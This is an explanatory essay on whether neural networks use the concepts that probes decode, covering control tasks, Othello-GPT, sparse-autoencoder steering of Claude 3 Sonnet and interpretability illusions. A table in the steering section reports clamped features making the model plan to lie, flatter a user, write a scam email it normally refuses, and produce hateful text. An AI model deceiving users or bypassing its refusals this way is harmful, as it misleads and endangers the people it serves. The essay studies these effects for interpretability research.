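# Representing a concept and using it: causal interventions on interpretable features in neural networks

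## Reading a concept from a network and showing that the network uses it

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior by what happens inside it. A network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Anyone with access to the network can record these numbers, and researchers can often read a human concept from them with high accuracy, such as the tense of a verb or the contents of one square on a game board. This doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. To find out, researchers have to change the numbers that represent the concept while the network is running and see whether the output changes too.

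An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer and position for a given input. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a running vector for each token, called the *residual stream*, from the first layer to the last. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations, or a single unit, that people have labeled with a concept. If "past tense" is a direction, activations that extend further along it represent past tense more strongly. Researchers find such directions in several ways, including with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

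A *probe* is a small classifier or regression model that predicts a concept from activations. The researcher freezes the network, runs it on examples with known labels, fits the probe to some of the recorded activations and scores it on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries for each possible label and picks the label with the largest sum, so its weights for each label form a direction in activation space. A nonlinear probe adds a small hidden layer, so it can do some computation of its own. A concept is *decodable* if a probe or another readout can recover it.

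An *intervention* changes an activation partway through the computation and runs the remaining layers on the changed value. The researcher can add a multiple of a feature's direction (*steering*), remove the concept's information (*ablation*), or replace its representation with another concept's (a *swap*). A network *uses* a concept it represents when changing only that representation changes the network's behavior in the way one would expect from the concept. A decodable concept is *inert* for a given behavior when the interventions tried so far leave that behavior unchanged.

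A representation is *necessary* for a behavior if removing it destroys the behavior, and *sufficient* if installing it produces the behavior. A representation can be sufficient without being necessary if the network holds a second copy of the concept elsewhere, because removing one copy may then have no effect. An intervention is *specific* if it changes only the behavior that the concept should affect. For example, adding a "French" direction looks specific if the model answers in French and the answers stay correct, but if they also turn to gibberish, the edit may have broken the model. Experiments establish all three properties only for the inputs and edits tested.

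### A two-unit network

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden units that copy them:

h1 = x1, h2 = x2, output = h1.

A probe for x2 puts all its weight on h2 and decodes x2 perfectly. But setting h2 to 0, 1 or 500 doesn't change the output, because no later part of the network uses h2. No probe could reveal that h2 is unused, because fitting a probe doesn't involve the network's output.

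So far x1 and x2 have varied independently. Now suppose they agree on 90% of inputs, with 0 and 1 equally common for each. A probe for x2 that reads only h1 is right 90% of the time. A researcher who had recorded only that unit might label it "the x2 feature", steer along it, see the output change and wrongly conclude that the network uses x2, when it actually uses x1.

Even when both units are recorded, it is still possible to conclude wrongly that the network uses x2. A common method takes the average activation on inputs where x2 = 1, subtracts the average where x2 = 0, and treats the difference as the concept's direction. Between those two groups, h2 differs by 1 and h1 differs by 0.8 (0.9 against 0.1). The direction is therefore (0.8, 1), and a step along it moves the output by 0.8, entirely through h1. The 10% of inputs on which x1 and x2 disagree expose the mistake, because the output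 always follows x1 there. Changing h2 while holding h1 fixed also exposes it. Both checks are easy here because the list of concepts is complete, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

### Early warnings about probes

The first well-known warning about probes was that one can score well on a grammatical property either because the activations encode the property or because the probe has learned the task on its own. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned each word in a vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed at this control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

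A probe with one hidden layer, trained on activations from ELMo, an early language model, reached 97.3% accuracy on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. Accuracy on real tags, the usual score, doesn't distinguish the two probes, although the first is nearly as accurate on random tags. Cutting the first probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

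Control tasks have also drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects that a control task always gives an ambiguous word such as "love" the same tag, which makes the task unlike language and trivial to solve by memorizing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task and would have ranked as the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

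Two later papers propose baselines that fit the question more closely. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, trained a language model on programs that move a robot around a grid and probed it for the robot's intermediate positions, which never appeared in the training text. They then refit the probe to the positions that the same programs would produce if the commands had other meanings. Under conditions they specify, a drop in accuracy shows that the language model, and not only the probe, contributed to the original score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places every score between a floor (how well simple inputs alone predict the concept) and a ceiling (how well the full input can predict it). In a small transformer that pools simulated studies, the fraction of variance that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82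 to 0.47, while the probe's share of the gap between floor and ceiling went from 78% to 82%, so the score fell because the data had become less informative, not because the representation had become worse.

These controls all test whether the activations carry the concept. In the two-unit network, h2 does carry x2, so x2 would pass them and still have no effect on the output. Garg says that the method does not test causal use.

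Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a concept's presence in a network shows that the network uses it. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one set of networks, they kept only training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish valid inferences from invalid ones. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.79% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Probing a network of the same design, trained on the same amount of ordinary data, gave 82.93%.

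Much of the tense information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on other text. With random initial vectors, both figures fell to about 63%, still above chance and still almost equal. Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial version of the task, in which two strings of the letters a and b matched if they began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it from the network's activations with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden layers retained less of this irrelevant information.

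The argument is based on the design of the training task and involves no intervention. It shows that a network can encode a property that training does not reward. It does not strictly show that tense has no effect in those networks, since they might still respond differently to present-tense sentences, which they did not see in training. Later researchers tested such cases directly, for example with amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations and measures how task performance changes.

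### Othello-GPT

The best-known early case in which both halves of the test succeeded is a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves. The network was never given the board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

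Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network, which suggests that they relied partly on what the network had learned. The researchers then used gradient descent to change the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square altered, and ran the rest of the network. They repeated the edit at each layer from a chosen starting layer upward, because after a single edit, later layers would still receive information about the old board from elsewhere.

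To score an edit, they compared the network's top predictions with the full set of legal moves on the altered board and counted both missing and wrong moves as errors. Predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These impossible boards partly serve the same purpose as the 10% in the two-unit example, because they break the regularities of ordinary play that a merely correlated feature would have to rely on.

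The nonlinear probe might still have computed the board from something simpler. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits a follow-up by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), with resolving this doubt. They relabeled the squares as *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, relative to the player about to move, and a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. The earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels. A direction that means "mine" stands for black on one turn and white on the next, so no single linear readout of "black" can work on both turns. Ravichander and colleagues had suggested that a negative probing result can mean more than a positive one, but the Othello case is a reason to interpret negative results carefully too.

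The new directions simplified the edit to a vector addition. Adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for a square at every layer flipped the disc with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc with 0.02 errors. This is good evidence of sufficiency, and it also bears on specificity because the score counts errors across the whole set of legal moves.

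It is less clear whether the network needs its board representation to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onward, the network often predicts the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes decodable. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board representation still worked on 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, and they suggest that the network contains several circuits for predicting legal moves.

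Later work has identified parts of the mechanism. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report that other researchers have repeated the board edits and traced the color change to a neuron in an early layer that fires after a disc-trapping move and updates the represented board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes individual neurons using small decision trees over the board. Researchers have also applied the same combination of probing and editing to other tasks. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to Sudoku, where the representation follows the groups of cells that the rules constrain rather than individual cells. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess network Leela represents future moves and that these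 representations are crucial to its output in certain positions.

Cao and colleagues, however, report that a version of the Othello network trained on championship games instead of random ones can predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of the moves with other legal ones makes most of its games invalid. They infer that near-perfect decoding is compatible with memorized statistics. This inference may be a little strong for this example, since Li and colleagues' championship network was weaker from the start, with 5.17% illegal predictions and a probe error of at least 9.4%. Cao and colleagues also show that linear probes can tell legal moves from illegal ones in the network trained on random games. They leave to future work the causal question of whether anything in that network depends on this information.

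### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims into three levels, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is refusal, the behavior of a chat model that declines a harmful request. The first level is association. If a probe can accurately predict from a layer's activations whether the model refuses, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The second level is intervention. If replacing the activations changes the refusal rate over a set of prompts, then they affect refusal under the tested conditions. The third level is counterfactual and concerns a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with. Evidence from one level does not support claims at the next.

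In Othello-GPT, the 99.6% probe accuracy belongs to the first level and the average of 0.10 errors to the second. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the third level, because a component is necessary if *this* output would have been different without it. That standard is stricter than the common practice of ablating a component and reporting the average damage, but they consider testing both removal and installation a practical step toward meeting it.

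Counterfactuals are unusually easy to run in a neural network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with only one activation changed. The rerun shows what the edit did, but it is harder to know whether the edit changed the concept and nothing else. In the two-unit network, rerunning one input with h1 changed shows the effect of h1 on that input, but a researcher who has mislabeled the unit will draw a false conclusion about x2.

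Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half can be read as claiming more than the method supports. The figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use merely by convention, and Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings. In their steering example, adding a direction reliably makes a model more likely to refuse, which shows that the experiment has found a way to influence refusal. To claim that the direction is the model's own variable for refusal, they would want evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of input, that it is limited to that concept, and that the edit combines as it should with the rest of the model's computation.

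## Steering and clamping a feature: the Golden Gate Bridge experiments

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known steering experiments on a commercial language model. They extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's models, and labeled features by reading the texts that activate them. To test whether the model uses these features, they fixed some of them at unusual values and observed what it wrote.

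### The sparse autoencoder

The method assumes that a network represents concepts as directions in activation space, and that it fits in more concepts than its activation vectors have entries by using nearly perpendicular directions. If only a few concepts are present at any one token, it should be possible to identify them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer network trained to do this.

Its first layer, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes one number for each feature i:

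fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector of weights and aᵢ a learned offset. The maximum keeps a feature at exactly zero until the weighted sum is large enough. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from these numbers:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average over many tokens:

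‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and λ sets the balance between the two. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the autoencoder could lower it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match. Templeton and colleagues treat the product fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖ as the feature's activation, so from here on each dᵢ can be taken to have length 1.

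Training an SAE, like training a probe, doesn't depend on what the model does with x afterwards, so the SAE may find features that no later layer uses.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The SAEs' training data contained no images or conversations in Claude's format, yet the feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" also activates on pictures of the bridge. It had the highest average activation of any feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek.

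### Clamping, step by step

To clamp a feature, the researchers run the model up to the middle layer and use the SAE to encode the activation x as a list of feature values. They decode the list into a reconstruction x̂ and keep the error, x − x̂, which is the part of x the SAE failed to capture. Then they set one feature's value to a chosen number c, decode the edited list, add the error back and run the remaining layers on the result. They do this at every token position.

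Since the decoder only adds up directions, everything except the edited feature cancels out, and the new activation is

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

If c equals the feature's current value, the formula leaves x unchanged. Without the error term, replacing x with x̂ would discard up to about a third of the variance, and any change in behavior might come from that loss. Clamping adds c − fᵢ(x) times the feature's direction, so the feature ends up at the same level everywhere. Where the feature is inactive, fᵢ(x) is zero, and clamping adds c times the direction, as steering does.

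Templeton and colleagues measure c in multiples of the highest activation they observed for the feature in the SAE's training data. They typically tried values between −10 and 10. The encoder never outputs a negative number, but c can be negative, and the edit then subtracts the feature's direction. When c was around 100 or −100, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever.

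Researchers usually had to clamp a feature to a value outside its observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features are normally active together, while a clamp raises only one. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the five most active features include one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate" and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Raising a single feature to 10 times its maximum therefore produces an off-distribution activation, a problem that also affects ablation.

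### A bridge and other transit infrastructure

Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature for the bridge was clamped to 10 times its maximum activation. Anthropic released a version of the model with this feature turned up, called Golden Gate Claude, which was online for 24 hours. It would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and if asked for a love story, it would write about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

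The result is good evidence that later layers use the feature's direction and that the clamp did not merely damage the model. If later layers ignored the direction, clamping it would have had no effect, and a merely damaged model would be unlikely to bring up the same landmark in reply after reply. The result is weaker evidence that the edit had specific effects. Anthropic called the edit "precise" and "surgical", and contrasted it with telling the model to play a part and with further training. The edit was confined to one direction, but most replies mentioned the bridge even where it was irrelevant. This is perhaps to be expected when a concept is forced on at every token, and it leaves open what a smaller or more local edit would have disturbed.

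Another feature activates on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, and Templeton and colleagues labeled it "transit infrastructure". When they clamped it to 5 times its maximum activation, the model mentioned a bridge in an answer that otherwise contained none. This makes it less likely that the first result was a peculiarity of one famous landmark. It is weaker evidence for the label, since a feature for bridges alone could have had the same effect.

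### Code errors and addition

The most informative experiments used computer code, where the correct output is clear. One feature activates on a misspelled variable name ("rihgt" for "right") in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also activates on division by zero and on invalid arguments, so it detects more than typos in code.

The researchers gave the model a correct function that adds two numbers, followed by a call to add 1 and 2, and clamped the feature to 3 times its maximum. The model continued with a well-formed error message that wrongly described adding two integers as invalid. This result left open the possibility that the feature only triggered error messages.

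They then gave the model the version with the misspelled name and clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum. Instead of an error, the model predicted 3, the sum that the correct code would have returned. General damage does not explain this well, because the model still had to work out what the function was meant to do. The switch explanation is still possible, since the correct sum might be the next most likely continuation once error messages are suppressed. But when the prompt ended with an extra marker for a new line of input, the same negative clamp made the model rewrite the function without the bug, which counts against the switch explanation. Templeton and colleagues caution that this behavior depends on the details of the prompt.

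The addition feature activates on the names of functions that add numbers. It also activates on a function that calls another function that adds, but not if the inner function multiplies. The researchers asked the model for the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2, and clamped the feature to 5 times its maximum. The model gave 3 instead of 2 and described the function as returning the sum of its arguments. This suggests that the feature does more than make words associated with addition more likely, since that effect alone would not have required a different numerical answer. Other arguments would have made a better test, because 3 also follows 1 and 2 in counting, but the model's explanation supports the interpretation that it had switched to addition.

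### The other features

Templeton and colleagues steered with many more features, several of which they chose for their possible relevance to safety.

| Feature | Clamp (multiple of maximum) | Situation | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | Writing a C program that copies a string | Reserved one byte too few and never freed the memory |
| Awareness of gender bias | 5 | Completing a sentence about a nurse | Used female pronouns instead of a mixture, and discussed the history of the profession |
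| Sycophantic praise | 5 | A user claims to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" | Praised the user's genius instead of correcting the claim |
| Secrecy | 5 | Reasoning on a scratchpad before answering | Planned to lie to the user |
| Internal conflict | 2 | A user has asked the model to forget a word | Revealed the word and explained that it can't forget, where it normally claims to have forgotten |
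| Scam emails | 10 | A request for an email asking someone for money | Wrote a scam where it normally refuses |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Not described | Alternated between racist tirades and condemning itself for them |
| AI assistant | −2 | Asked who it is | Called itself a person |

The gender-bias feature activates on text that discusses gender disparities in professions. Raising its activation led the model both to discuss the stereotype and to follow it, so the feature could equally be named after the stereotype or after awareness of it. The hatred result shows that the model can produce hateful text under extreme steering, but Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring that it would do so in normal operation.

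These are all individual examples. The researchers adjusted the steering strength separately for each feature and published transcripts without success rates. They made one informal comparison between the features and steering vectors built from one or two example texts with the concept and a similar number without it. In two of seven cases the simple vectors worked about as well as the features, and in the other five only the features worked. The comparison favors the features, because the researchers picked cases where steering with the feature was successful. They say that vectors built from more data might do as well as the features or better.

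### What it means to activate a silent feature

In most of these experiments, the researchers turned a feature on in a context where it is normally off, which is a reasonable way to test its label. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" came entirely from texts that activate the feature, and most of the strongest ones already mention the bridge. Raising the feature in those texts would prove little, because the model might have continued about the bridge anyway. A question about how to spend $10 has nothing to do with the bridge, so if the bridge appears in the answer, the edit caused it. The researchers also chose the label without using the model's outputs, so the prediction that raising the feature would make the model mention the bridge could have failed.

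The same choice of context limits what we can learn from the experiment about the feature's ordinary role. The clamped model could behave the same way even if, when reading about the bridge, it normally relies on the other features active on the word "Bridge" and its later layers hardly respond to this one at its normal strength. A strong push along one direction also moves the activation along every direction that is not perpendicular to it. If the cosine between another direction and the bridge direction is only 0.1, a clamp at 10 times the bridge feature's maximum moves the activation along that other direction by the full value of that maximum. The directions closest to the bridge feature's include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco landmarks, so some of the effect could come from movement along those directions.

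To find out what a feature normally does, researchers have to intervene where it is normally active. Templeton and colleagues did this for a few prompts. In one, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". They set each active feature to zero, one position at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" changed. The largest effects came from a feature for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, which was already active on the words "John feels". They also found features for intermediate concepts on a trivia question about the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

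The addition feature has some support of this kind too. When the model processed code containing an addition, the feature was among the ten with the highest *attribution*, a quick linear estimate of how switching a feature off would change the output. The evidence that the bridge feature has an effect comes from turning it up.

### Is it a bridge feature?

The label itself is also disputed. To check it, Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 texts that activate the feature from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Almost all the texts with strong activations fitted the label. Weaker activations also occurred on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. The transit feature activates weakly on less closely related text, including mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

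Readers of the paper objected that weak activations are far more common than strong ones. By the paper's own ratings, the median text that activates the bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The label therefore describes only the top of the feature's range, and the steering experiment clamps the feature to 10 times its maximum. "The Golden Gate Bridge" may correctly describe what the feature does at that extreme, even if the model mostly uses it for something else.

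Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations have the most impact on behavior, so the label's accuracy matters most there. They don't expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful, and have found that rounding them down to zero adds little to the SAE's reconstruction error. They also list several possible causes. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is. The SAE might separate features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strengths.

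The reply is plausible but incomplete. Reconstruction error measures how well the SAE copies an activation, and a small change in the activation could still matter to later layers. There is also evidence against equating strength with importance. On the paper's prompts about John and Kobe Bryant, the correlation between how active a feature was and how much its ablation changed the output was only 0.12. This doesn't refute the reply, which concerns strong and weak activations of the same feature, because the correlation compares different features. A direct test would set only the bridge feature's weak activations to zero on ordinary text and measure the change in the model's predictions. Clamping the feature to 10 times its maximum can't settle the question because it doesn't test weak activations.

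### Measuring success against coherence

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured how often steering works and how much it degrades the output, which demonstrations with hand-picked prompts don't show. They tested four smaller models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They chose ten topics in the style of Golden Gate Claude, such as coffee, chess, snow, yoga and San Francisco, and wrote 210 open-ended prompts whose answers could mention any of them ("What is your favorite dad joke?"). An intervention succeeded if the topic's word appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model rated each output for *coherence*, meaning grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt, and its ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model).

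Bhalla and colleagues compared SAE features with probes, steering vectors and the *logit lens*. A language model produces its output by multiplying its final activation by an unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. A variant called the tuned lens first applies a learned correction to the activation. Bhalla and colleagues also ran the logit lens in reverse by raising the score for a token such as "yoga" and converting the edited scores back into an activation.

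The two lenses generally did best, succeeding in about 50% and 60% of cases while the text stayed within one point of the model's normal coherence. SAE features, probes and steering vectors needed larger edits and gave a worse trade-off. Every method did worse than asking the model to talk about the topic. Strong edits made the text repetitive, and with the lenses the repeated word was often the topic itself ("Yoga Yoga Yoga"). According to Bhalla and colleagues, AxBench, a steering benchmark that another group published in 2025, led to similar conclusions.

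The lenses outperformed the other methods except for a supervised dictionary released with AxBench, which was available for only one model. Unlike an SAE, this dictionary learns its directions from labeled concepts, and researchers can train it specifically for interventions.

Bhalla and colleagues attribute the poor performance of SAEs mainly to unreliable labels. For example, a feature labeled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to encode beans and coffee beans, so steering with it raised mentions of coffee only some of the time. Labels based on the text that activates a feature can be wrong in this way, and here the error showed in the model's measured behavior.

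Their comparison is probably a little unfair to SAEs. They pass the edited reconstruction to the model without adding back the reconstruction error, so an SAE edit disturbs the activation even if no feature is changed. They also count an edit as successful when the model produces a particular word, which favors the lenses because they raise that word's score. The logit lens could not be used to make the model write in French. Across French, religious language and gendered language, no steering method was consistently best, and prompting was generally better than all of them. The SAE edits tended to cause repetition or claims such as that the piano "is actually a Christian Muslim".

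Prompting is a demanding standard for methods of controlling a model, but it is less relevant to whether the model uses a concept it represents. A prompt changes everything the model computes from that point on, so a successful prompt doesn't show which internal representation caused the change in output. The success rates are relevant to that question because they show that a feature with a sensible label often doesn't have the effect expected from its label.

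### Features that detect and features that produce

A possible reason is that one concept can have several quite different directions that affect the output. Bhalla and colleagues found this in the same study when they compared, for each topic, the directions in which the methods moved the activation. SAE edits pointed in somewhat similar directions to those of probes and steering vectors, but were nearly perpendicular to those of the two lenses, even when all of these methods succeeded.

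One speculation is that SAE features, probes and steering vectors are biased toward what the model has already read, because of how researchers train and label them. Lenses, by contrast, are built to reveal what the model is about to write. On this view, one should distinguish features that detect a concept in the input from features that produce it in the output. The texts that activate a feature are direct evidence only of what it detects. To learn what it produces, one has to raise its activation and look at the output. A feature may detect a concept well but produce it badly, or the reverse.

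The bridge feature seems both to detect the bridge and to influence the model's output, though its label was based only on what it detects. The code-error feature likewise detects bugs and causes the model to produce error messages. But Templeton and colleagues chose these examples for display from millions of features, so they are little evidence of how common the combination is.

The probes in this comparison were poor tools for steering behavior, even though they classified every topic with 100% accuracy in every model, on both training and test data. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the training data, the same problem that misled the researcher in the two-unit network.

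### Predicting where steering will work

If detection is a poor guide to where steering works, a measure closer to the model's output might be a better one. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested the logit lens as such a measure. He counted how often the lens, applied at a given layer, ranks the right answer first on prompts with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". He called this *linear accuracy*. He then made a steering vector for a chosen answer from a difference of averages, as in the two-unit example. He added the vector to the activations on prompts with other answers and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose.

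Across 24 two-answer concepts in five models, the peak linear accuracy of a concept predicted how well it could be steered, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. A trained probe did not help in choosing a layer to steer, because in a 26-layer model it classified the concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, even though steering at the early layers had no effect. At layer 22 of the same model, a vector for "Paris" changed the completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France", but the same method had no effect at layer 13.

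Billa's explanation is that the final readout is roughly linear, so adding a vector shifts the output according to the scores the unembedding matrix would give that vector. If the score for the target token is high, that token becomes more likely.

The prediction has limits. Part of the correlation comes from concepts with linear accuracy near zero, which hardly steer. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models, although it stays at 0.84 or above on three others. A set of concepts that varied more in the number of possible answers and the format of the prompts gave no significant correlation (0.18). The measure also concerns single-token answers, so a test based on the next word might miss a concept that matters to the computation in the middle layers but doesn't yet point toward any particular word.

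For Golden Gate Claude, Templeton and colleagues intervened in the middle layer, where Billa could not steer factual concepts. Billa suggests that SAE features can extract information that is present there in a nonlinear form, but he has not tested this. One difficulty is that clamping an inactive feature adds a fixed vector, as his own steering method does. If clamping works in the middle layer and his method fails, the difference must come from the vector's direction or size, or from the models and tasks. No experiment has yet varied these one at a time.

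## How steering can succeed through a route the model does not normally use

Editing a concept's direction can change the output in the way we would expect if the model used the concept, even if the model normally produces that output in a different way. This false positive is harder to notice than damage to the model because the output looks right. It can arise when the edited direction combines two components. One tracks the concept but has no effect on later layers, and the other affects later layers but stays constant on normal inputs.

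### A worked example

Suppose one component of a network holds two numbers, d and m, and outputs 5m. The number d is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing depends on d. The number m is 0 on all normal inputs, so the component outputs 0 on all of them. If the network's behavior on these inputs depends on the concept, another component must be responsible.

A researcher who doesn't know this might test the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 with a swap. This means running the network on a source input and a target input, measuring how far each activation extends along v, and moving the target's activation along v until it matches the source's:

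new state = target + (v · source − v · target) v

If the source has d = 1 and the target has d = −1, their states are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their components along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the swap adds √2 v = (1, 1) to the target's state. The new state is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 5. A swap in the opposite direction gives (0, −1) and an output of −5. The researcher sees the output rise when the swap installs the concept and fall when it removes it.

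Neither number produces this effect alone. Swapping only d gives the state (1, 0) and an output of 0. Swapping only m changes nothing, because m is 0 in both inputs. Swapping the entire state also gives an output of 0. Swapping along the mixed direction works because the difference in d determines how far the state moves, and that movement also changes m, which never represented the concept. The swap therefore fails the condition that it should change only the concept's representation.

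In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call a direction like that of d *causally disconnected* and one like that of m *dormant*. They call the swap's apparent success an interpretability illusion.

### Distributed alignment search

An optimizer might find such a direction, though nobody is likely to choose one by hand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction along which to swap activations. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm for the behavior, with an intermediate variable such as "the repeated name came first". For any source and target input, the algorithm gives the answer that should follow from swapping this variable. DAS starts with a random direction, swaps activations along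 it, and adjusts it by gradient descent until the network tends to give that answer. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

For variables that need more than one dimension, DAS learns a rotation of the activation space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. The researcher normally chooses how many coordinates to swap, although a variant introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

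In two experiments, Geiger and colleagues found directions that perfectly matched their proposed variables, which were whether two items are equal and whether one word entails another. They could then break the representation of entailment down into representations of the individual words, but could not do the same for equality. So even a perfect score does not always show which variable the network represents.

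A probe can find a concept that has no effect on the model's output. DAS avoids this by searching for a direction that produces the right output, but the direction it finds may work through a route the model does not normally use.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a book to". The model should continue with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that it does this with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this record to copy the other name.

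The MLP of layer 8 lies between them, and earlier research had found that it contributes little. It processes each token's vector separately, computing 3,072 hidden values and multiplying them by a matrix to get 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space, three-quarters of the total, are therefore causally disconnected, meaning that they cannot affect anything later.

The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name position in the MLP's hidden values and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped values along each direction and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name this removed. A score above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later computation and repeated the swap along what was left.

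| Swap | Preference removed (MLP) | Answers flipped (MLP) | Preference removed (residual stream) | Answers flipped (residual stream) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP behaves much like the two-number example. Swapping along the learned direction removes almost half of the preference, but most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot itself influence the output. Swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps work. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP has learned.

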